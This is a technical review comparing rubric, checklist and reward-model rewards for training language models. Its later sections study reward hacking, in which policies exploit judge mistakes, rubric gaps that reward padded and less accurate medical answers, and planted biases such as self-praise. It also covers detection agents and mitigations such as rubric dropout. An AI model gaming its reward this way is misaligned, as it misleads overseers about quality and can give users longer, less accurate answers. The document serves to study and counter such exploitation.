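Suppose A is the preferred refund message and, with no rubric, the judge gives it a 60% chance of being better, a margin of 0.41. A rubric about including the date raises the chance to 90%, a margin of 2.20, and counts as helpful. A rubric about warmth lowers it to 30%, a margin of −0.85, and counts as misleading. A rubric about length that gives 55%, a margin of 0.20, is neither, because the judge still prefers A but less strongly.

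Two models then train on the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair. The writer learns to prefer the helpful rubric through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The judge learns through GRPO, with separate rewards for picking the preferred answer, correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading, and using the right format. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

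| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 74.7% | 55.0% |
| With rubrics from its own base model | 75.6% | 52.8% |
| With rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| C2 | 78.5% | 58.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the result obtained with rubrics from a model four times larger. Tulu 3 fell far short of it, so the method depends heavily on the base model. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the judge without rubrics, but it still scored about 2 to 3 points higher on RewardBench when that judge used the same number of tokens to vote repeatedly.

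Learning to reject misleading rubrics made the Qwen judge much more robust to poor ones. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. The weaker Tulu judge sometimes rejected useful rubrics. A rubric still counts as misleading if it leads the judge away from the preference label, so if the rater had wrongly preferred B, C2 would learn to reject the rubric that requires the date.

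### DeepSeek's reported practice

DeepSeek has since used this approach to train its main models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 series, states that the company no longer uses scalar reward models in this stage of training. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's answers.

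DeepSeek uses the policy as its own reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge answers as well as write them, so that improvements in its reasoning can carry over to the scores it gives. DeepSeek does this while training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them. The report says the approach needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations and gives robust scores, but it includes no measurements alongside those claims.

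When the policy and the judge share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, so the same answer can get a different score later in training even under the same rubric. The policy may also overlook the same mistakes when judging an answer as when writing one.

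## Comparing the two by the models they train

DeepSeek published no measurements to support its move away from scalar reward models, but two research teams have trained the same policy with both kinds of reward. In both studies, the policy trained on criteria written for each prompt followed detailed instructions better. Training with a reward model gave better results on general conversation and writing than training with written criteria alone.

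### Checklists against two reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses direct preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions. For each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, a scorer picked the better of two sampled answers. The model was trained on the 40% of pairs that the scorer separated most clearly.

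Two of the scorers were reward models, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. The others used the same 72-billion-parameter judge, which was given no criteria, four fixed criteria (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), or a checklist for each prompt.

| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
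| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, no criteria | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklist for each prompt | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as a word count. InFoBench and FollowBench measure how many of a prompt's constraints an answer meets. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a judge to pick the better of two whole answers, and the figures here are adjusted for style or length. The paper gives Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but its four component scores average 76.4.

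Only the checklists improved the policy on all five tests. The IFEval gain is small and comes mostly from a lenient version of the test that tidies each answer before checking it. Under strict checking, the share of prompts with every requirement met went from 72.5% to 72.6%, and the team warns that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise. The gains on InFoBench and FollowBench are more convincing. On FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer may cover, the rate of full success rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists but fell to 52.8% with Skywork.

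Skywork won on both tests of general conversation. Adjusting for length reduced its AlpacaEval lead over checklists from 8.6 points to 4.4, so about half of the unadjusted lead was associated with longer answers. ArmoRM and the four fixed criteria also beat the checklists on AlpacaEval.

The best-controlled comparison uses the same 72-billion-parameter judge with and without a checklist. With the checklist, the trained policy scored 2.9 to 8.0 points higher than without it on all five tests. Training without the checklist left the policy worse than no training on four of them. One of the team's examples suggests why. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation into Spanish and a garbled mixture of languages, but with the checklist it gave them 95 and 0.

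Skywork could distinguish between those translations, but it also gave very different scores to equally good answers. When a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", Skywork scored two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Since the team trained on the pairs with the largest score gaps, the policy may have learned wording preferences from Skywork's scores that were unrelated to the instruction.

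The checklist scores also included results from small programs. The checklists still helped without these programs, but less. Answers then met all of their FollowBench constraints 73.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the full method and 71.4% for the starting model.

The result also depended on how the team wrote the checklists. The figures above are for checklists based on sample answers. Checklists extracted directly from the instruction did equally well on InFoBench, but barely changed the share of FollowBench constraints met (82.5%) and lowered all four IFEval scores. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for checklists based on sample answers, on tests of detailed instructions.

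### Changing only the reward in reinforcement learning

The checklist team's policy learned from a fixed set of answers, so it had little chance to exploit any of the scorers. Weng and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new answers and the scorer keeps grading them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with five different rewards, using the same prompts, rollout settings and training budget for each. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, from a newer generation than the one the checklist team used.

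| Reward | IFEval (strict) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Holistic score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, holistic score and checkers | 69.2 | 59.3 |

They also tested the policies on IFBench, a harder test of following exact instructions. Across the three tests, the starting policy averaged 40.3. Training raised this to 44.2 with Skywork, 47.2 with rubrics alone, 47.8 with rubrics and a holistic score, and 49.9 when checkers were added to those two.

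Nearly all of the 3-point gap between Skywork and rubrics alone comes from IFEval. Written criteria can't explain it, because the same judge did just as well on IFEval when it gave a holistic score with no criteria. The cause must be some other difference between the two scorers, such as their size or what they learned in training. The rubric helped on WritingBench, where it scored 4.7 points higher than the holistic score, but Skywork scored higher than both.

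Identical training settings may also suit one reward better than another. The fixed multiplier of 6 that Weng and colleagues use suits rewards between 0 and 1. Skywork's raw scores have no fixed range, so the strength of the training updates depends on how the developer rescales the scores.

Adding the holistic score to the rubric raised each test score by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The checkers raised scores more, particularly on IFEval. About 5,000 of the 13,000 training prompts came from a dataset of exact constraints, such as required phrases and paragraph counts, and IFEval tests similar constraints. The team removed prompts that overlapped with the tests, but the policy had still been trained on that type of task with an exact scorer.

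The checkers also corrected mistakes in the reward. On 100 prompts of this type with 16 answers each, the highest-scoring answer met every exact constraint 48.0% of the time without checkers and 69.5% with them.

Weng and colleagues then used the full reward to train three stronger policies, whose average scores on five tests rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. They did not train those policies with a reward model for comparison.

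### Ranking answers without training

Testing a scorer on labelled answers takes much less compute than training a policy with it. Weng and colleagues ran such a test on RewardBench 2, using two judges.

| Scorer | Older judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Newer judge (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score only | 66.3 | 80.0 |
| Rubric only | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 76.5 | 84.7 |
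| Rubric, holistic score and checkers | 78.1 | 85.1 |

Replacing the holistic score with the rubric raised the older judge's score by 5.9 points but lowered the newer judge's. Both judges did best with the rubric and holistic score combined. With the full combination, the newer judge beat Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1, by 1 point, and the older judge trailed it by 6. On RM-Bench, Skywork scored 92.8 and the newer judge scored 91.1, although the judge was slightly ahead on the hardest pairs.

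The overall scores on RewardBench 2 are close, but the scores in individual categories differ widely. The newer judge with the full combination scored 97.3 to Skywork's 81.2 on questions with several equally correct answers, and 88.1 to 77.6 on mathematics. Skywork scored 98.4 to the judge's 82.7 on the "Focus" category, which uses general requests to test whether the scorer prefers good, on-topic answers. Skywork also scored higher on factuality and safety. A developer should therefore look at the categories closest to the training prompts.

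These tests are a poor guide to which reward will train the better policy. Rubrics alone ranked answers 7 points less accurately than Skywork-Reward-V2 but produced the policy with the higher average score. The checklist team also found that the less accurate reward trained the better policy. On the original RewardBench, their Skywork model was right on 98.1% of reasoning pairs and 93.0% of safety pairs, while checklist scores were right on 88.5% and 71.4%. One likely reason is that the answers in a benchmark pair often differ clearly, whereas a training reward has to separate similar answers from the same policy. The safety result still matters, and the team says that checklists are not a substitute for safety training.

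### Why an overall mark helps

Averaging several judgements reduces noise if the judgements make different mistakes. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a rubric. Suppose the judge's verdict on each criterion contains an independent random error with variance τ². The error in the weighted average then has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

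where w_j is the weight of criterion j and M_eff is the effective number of criteria. For the four-item rubric for Dana's refund message, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, M_eff is 2.9²/2.39, or about 3.5. The variance is therefore less than a third of that for a single verdict.

Bhattarai and colleagues point out that errors affecting all the criteria do not average out in this way. If the errors in any two verdicts have correlation ρ, the variance becomes τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M_eff). With ρ at 0.5, Dana's rubric would remove only about 36% of the variance, and adding more criteria could never remove more than half. A missing criterion is worse, because it causes the same mistake every time the judge scores an answer.

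A holistic score can catch what the criteria leave out. Consider the earlier message that blames Dana for the delay, which gets a rubric score of 1.0 to answer A's 0.90. Both messages pass the two checkers. Suppose a judge asked for an overall mark gives A 9 out of 10 and the message that blames Dana 4. The hybrid reward of Weng and colleagues, in which α is the weight of the holistic score, then gives:

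| Weight of holistic score (α) | Answer A | Message blaming Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A gets the higher reward only while α is above about 0.21. Since Weng and colleagues reduce α from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, the reward in this example would start to favour blaming Dana after about step 630. They did not compare this schedule with a constant weight. A developer who expects gaps in the rubrics has good reason to keep some weight on the holistic score.

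The rubric, in turn, compensates for weaknesses in the holistic score. A judge that favors answer B for its warmth may overlook the missing date unless the rubric includes a criterion for it.

A further experiment by Weng and colleagues supports this explanation. When they used an open-weight model instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 2.0 points for rubrics alone but by only 0.6 for the full combination. The other parts of the reward made up for most of the loss in rubric quality.

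### Whether criteria should change with the prompt

The checklist study also compared per-prompt checklists with four fixed criteria, using the same judge. The checklists beat the fixed criteria by about 4 points on each of the three tests of detailed instructions, but by only 0.5 points on Arena-Hard, and they were 1.6 points behind on AlpacaEval. This makes sense because a fixed criterion such as "helpfulness" covers much of what people want from a general conversation but does not specify that a message needs a particular date.

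Gunjal and colleagues found that generic rubrics did worse than per-prompt ones in their medical and science experiments. They also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge comparing the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
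| Rubric written from the prompt and a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric written from the prompt alone raised the score by 8.1 points over a plain judge, about as much as giving the judge a reference answer. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. These gains are large, but the experiment didn't include a policy trained with a preference-based reward model, so it doesn't show whether rubrics work better than that kind of model.

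HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics. In the team's main experiments, the best rubric method beat the plain judge by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The policies in the two tests were trained on different data, so the contrast is only suggestive. The gain does not seem to come from copying the test's own criteria, because rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers.

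Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, tested per-prompt criteria for labelling preference data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset originally labelled using fixed criteria, and used them to relabel the answers. Training on the new labels with direct preference optimisation raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 16.6 to 18.0 for one model and from 16.9 to 19.3 for another. The original labels came from an earlier version of GPT-4, so the change of labelling model may explain some of the improvement.

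### What CARMO's theorem proves

Gupta and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument against fixed criteria. Let c₁ to c_n be any finite set of criteria, each of which gives a number to a prompt and answer. Their theorem states that there is some true reward R, which varies between answers, for which

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_n,\, b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i - b\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

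Here the a_i are weights and b is a constant. The right-hand side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always guessing the average reward, and no weighting of the criteria can do better for this R. The proof treats the criteria as directions in a space of possible rewards. A finite number of criteria cannot span the whole space, so some reward is always at right angles to all of them.

Suppose, for example, that half the prompts ask for refund notices, which should be short, and half ask for tutorials, which should be long. The only criterion, c, is 1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one. The true reward is c for refund notices and −c for tutorials. If short and long answers are equally common for both kinds of prompt, c is uncorrelated with the true reward, because rewarding brevity helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the rest.

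This is a fair objection to giving every prompt the same list with the same weights. It doesn't apply to a learned reward model that reads the prompt, because such a model can learn to reward brevity in one case and length in the other. ArmoRM weights its ratings according to the prompt, so it could also do this if it had separate ratings for brevity and detail.

The theorem does not favour per-prompt rubrics either. It allows a criterion to be any function of the prompt and answer, and a per-prompt rubric's total score is one such function. If we take that total as c₁, with no other criteria, the theorem gives a true reward that is uncorrelated with it. The same is true of a reward model's score. In the theorem, the true reward is chosen after the scorer is fixed, so there is always a goal that the scorer misses. A developer starts with a goal and then looks for a scorer, and for any given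 goal a single well-chosen criterion would be enough, such as "the length suits the request" in the example.

Gupta and colleagues say their theorems illustrate how methods with fixed criteria can fail, but do not refute those methods' performance in practice. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues make the much stronger claim that theory and experiments suggest checklists consistently outperform scalar reward models. This theorem does not support that claim, and Skywork's wins on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard show that checklists do not consistently win.

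### When preferences track quality better

Rubrics did badly in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional legal work. The study used expert-written rubrics and 30 tasks designed by former lawyers at large firms, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 lawyers either scored answers with the rubric or chose the better of two answers.

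| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Chance that one judgement favours the better level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time for one judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for individual judgements. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for one task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The team also pooled about 17 votes for each pair of levels in each task, and a majority of 17 voters will usually be right even if each is right only 67% of the time. The second row, where the gap is about 13 points, is more relevant to training because a reward often depends on one judgement of each answer.

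Length accounts for much of that gap. The better answers were usually longer, so the team repeated 300 comparisons with new versions in which the worse answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. But longer legal work may be better if it covers more of the unusual cases. The team also did not adjust the rubric scores for length. A reward model trained on these preferences would probably learn to favour length whether or not it reflected quality.

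The rubrics may also have tested the wrong things. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers at different levels received the same score. If a rubric only awards points for mentioning a clause, a memo earns nothing extra for analysing the clause more deeply. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers, the better ones earned more points but also lost more through deductions, and its rubric scores were much more accurate without the deductions. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as graders favoured the better level more often with pairwise comparisons than with rubrics.

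These results are evidence against scoring one answer at a time with these rubrics, but they don't show that a learned reward model would do better. A learned reward model also scores each answer separately, although it learns from pairwise choices, and the team trained neither a reward model nor a policy.

Developers can also use a rubric to compare answers. Jia and colleagues, whose judge writes criteria for each pair, argue that scoring answers separately limits how finely a judge can distinguish them. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares rollouts with each other on each criterion. It averaged 63.0 on four tests of open-ended tasks, while DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that scored each rollout separately against its rubric, averaged 56.1. Part of the gain comes from how *MatrixReward* sets weights, but another method based on comparisons also reached 61.8.

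The evidence from law is less clear. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes pairwise comparison as the strongest challenge to rubrics when the task is to rank answers by quality. It also cites a study of US exams in which a judge that compared answers using the rubric did no better than one that scored them separately.

### Differences besides the criteria

None of the training comparisons isolates the effect of writing criteria down. The checklist team used a judge with 72 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion and 8 billion for the reward models, and averaged 25 of its scores for each checklist item. Training with the same judge but no checklist produced a worse policy, so the judge's size alone does not explain the result. Weng and colleagues used a judge with 35 billion parameters, only about 3 billion of which were active for each token, so it was not clearly more powerful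 than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. However, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so the rubric reward also drew on a much stronger model's knowledge.

Both teams used reward models that other developers had trained on general preference data, and neither trained one on comparisons of answers to its own prompts. A developer who can afford to have GPT-5 write rubrics for 13,000 prompts could instead have it compare answers to those prompts and use the results to adapt a reward model. The adapted model would be a fairer baseline, particularly for prompts with exact instructions, which may make up only a small part of general preference data.

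Which method does better also depends on the benchmark. InFoBench, FollowBench and HealthBench grade answers against lists of requirements, much as a rubric reward does. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare answers on overall quality, which is closer to what a reward model learns to predict. In most of the results, each method does better on the benchmarks that resemble its reward. WritingBench is an exception. It grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt, but a model trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 still scored higher than one trained with rubrics alone.

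## Detecting when training exploits the reward

A policy's final benchmark score doesn't show whether the policy was better halfway through training. If training continues long enough against an imperfect scorer, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers first measured this effect, called over-optimisation, on single reward models, and more recent studies have found it in training with rubrics too.

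### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

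The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In reinforcement learning it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast exploitation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1}. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the peak is about 1.8, at d = 4.5. At d = 12.2, the policy is no better than when it started.

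Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never decline.

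Training without a reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and correcting for length did not remove it. Developers also can't calculate a stopping point from the size of the preference dataset, because the 2022 study found no clear law for that, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

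### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Some scoring errors do far more damage than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, rescale the proxy score u so that the starting policy's answers spread evenly from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the true quality of answers with score u, the average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\, du}$$

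where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When λ is 1, the top tenth of scores carries 15% of the weight in this average. When λ is 0.1, which lets the policy move much further, it carries 63%. A scorer that confuses bad answers with mediocre ones therefore does little harm under strong optimisation, but one that gives its top scores to the wrong answers does a lot. In the team's calculations, ranking only the best 10% of answers correctly was enough to get close to the best possible result at moderate strength.

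The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers always get the same score. Real reward models violate this assumption whenever they give higher scores for length or a particular style.

To build a scorer that can tell excellent answers from very good ones, a developer needs examples of both, but a starting policy rarely produces them. Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. Training a reward model directly on these answers could teach it the stronger models' mannerisms, so the team uses the answers to improve rubrics instead. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and adds criteria that distinguish them, then repeats the process with the revised rubric.

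On health questions, a policy trained with rubrics written from the prompt alone won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model of the same size. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised the win rate only to 22.4%, while one pair of excellent answers raised it to 26.5% and four diverse pairs to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. But the score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

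### Mistakes by the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) is the most detailed study so far of exploitation in rubric training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science prompts, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

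Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose that at step 125 the training judge newly credits a message to Dana with giving the date (weight 0.7) and thanking her (weight 0.3). The message thanks her, but it promises the refund only "by the middle of March", and all three panel judges reject the date criterion. The exploitation rate is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70%. If one panel judge had accepted the date, the rate would be zero.

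| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medicine, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The trend in exploitation is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every checkpoint, even if the policy has learned nothing. These mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once real progress slows. But the weak judge's score kept rising during training after the panel's score had levelled off, which random mistakes would not cause. HealthBench shows the same loss of quality. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while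 the one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Exploitation increased similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error.

| Judge's error | Share | Example for Dana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "States the delay and gives the new date" passes without a date |
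| Treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | "Sorry you're still waiting" passes as a plain statement of the delay |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | "The middle of March" passes as 14 March |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Developers can prevent some of these errors when they write the rubric, by splitting compound criteria to remove the opportunity for partial credit and by having a program check exact dates.

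### Gaps in the rubric

A stronger judge does not make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. A panel of model judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
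|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

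Longer answers contained more false statements, mainly because they contained more statements. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria made more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher. A patient who has to act on an answer is still worse off when it contains more errors.

Even the judges without a rubric had instructions that named the first five qualities in the table and included a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions favour the original model, so 78.4% may overstate how many readers would prefer it. They don't account for the drop in factual correctness, which all three judges reported.

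Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judge errors and rubric gaps therefore both contributed to the loss, and the rubric's share would remain even with a perfect judge. Each configuration was trained only once.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a bias themselves:

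$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

J_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a specific format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the biased score and tracked J_clean separately. They placed the start of exploitation at the step where the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

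The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature appeared more often in successful answers.

| Training prompts | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
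| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of prompts, exploitation began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. This makes sense because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including habits that didn't contribute to its success. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the team changed the size of the bonus. This is a problem for developers, because the habits that training exploits first may be the ones that look most like good writing. The team suspects that two runs showed no exploitation because the policy produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

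Self-praise did the most damage. The policy that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. But on Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise from the instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained cleanly. A benchmark in which another model judges which answer is better overall can therefore fail to detect self-praise, or even score it higher.

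Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when the shortcut took hold. The best version found the problem in all six runs, and its estimated starting points missed the reference ranges by a total of 11 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the problem in three of the six runs. A single self-praising answer may look harmless, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares answers from different stages of training.

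### Four ways to make exploitation harder

One remedy is to refine rubrics using excellent answers, as *Chasing the Tail* does. A simpler one is to add the same criterion to every rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses a universal criterion that requires a direct answer suited to the context, with no excessive or off-topic material, and gives it the maximum weight of 100. Such a criterion would address some of the padding that Scale AI found. If Dana's rubric included one with a weight of 1.0, the total weight would be 3.9, and a padded message would lose about 26% of its score. But every checklist in the study's main runs included the criterion, so the results don't show how much it helped. The criterion also combines several requirements, which can lead to the partial credit described above, and it doesn't address false statements.

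Developers can also attack and repair the rubric before training starts, as Rubric Armor does. Yang and colleagues found that the attacker has to write an actual bad answer. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses, accuracy on answer pairs was 71.7%, versus 77.1% for the full method.

They then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and Rubric Armor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 18.2 using rubrics written directly from the prompt. The gains remained after adjusting for length, which is indirect evidence of less exploitation. Scoring the policy with a second judge throughout training would have been a stronger test.

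A fourth approach changes which criteria count from one training step to the next. Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to a single rubric, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard remedy for overfitting. At each step it removes a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and scores every rollout in the group on the rest. The policy can't rely on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, because that criterion is often missing.

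With Dana's four-item rubric, the method could remove one criterion at a time. Without the criterion for thanking her, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.73. Without the criterion for the date, A scores 0.86 and B scores 1.00, so training would favour B for that step even though it omits the date. The full rubric's preferences still dominate on average over many steps, but this noise is a real drawback when a rubric is short or depends on one essential criterion.

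The team trained 8-billion-parameter policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger second judge on separate benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
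|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout to the end. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell exactly when to stop. Some of the decline in science may also come from truncated answers, since every late answer in the ordinary run hit the length limit.

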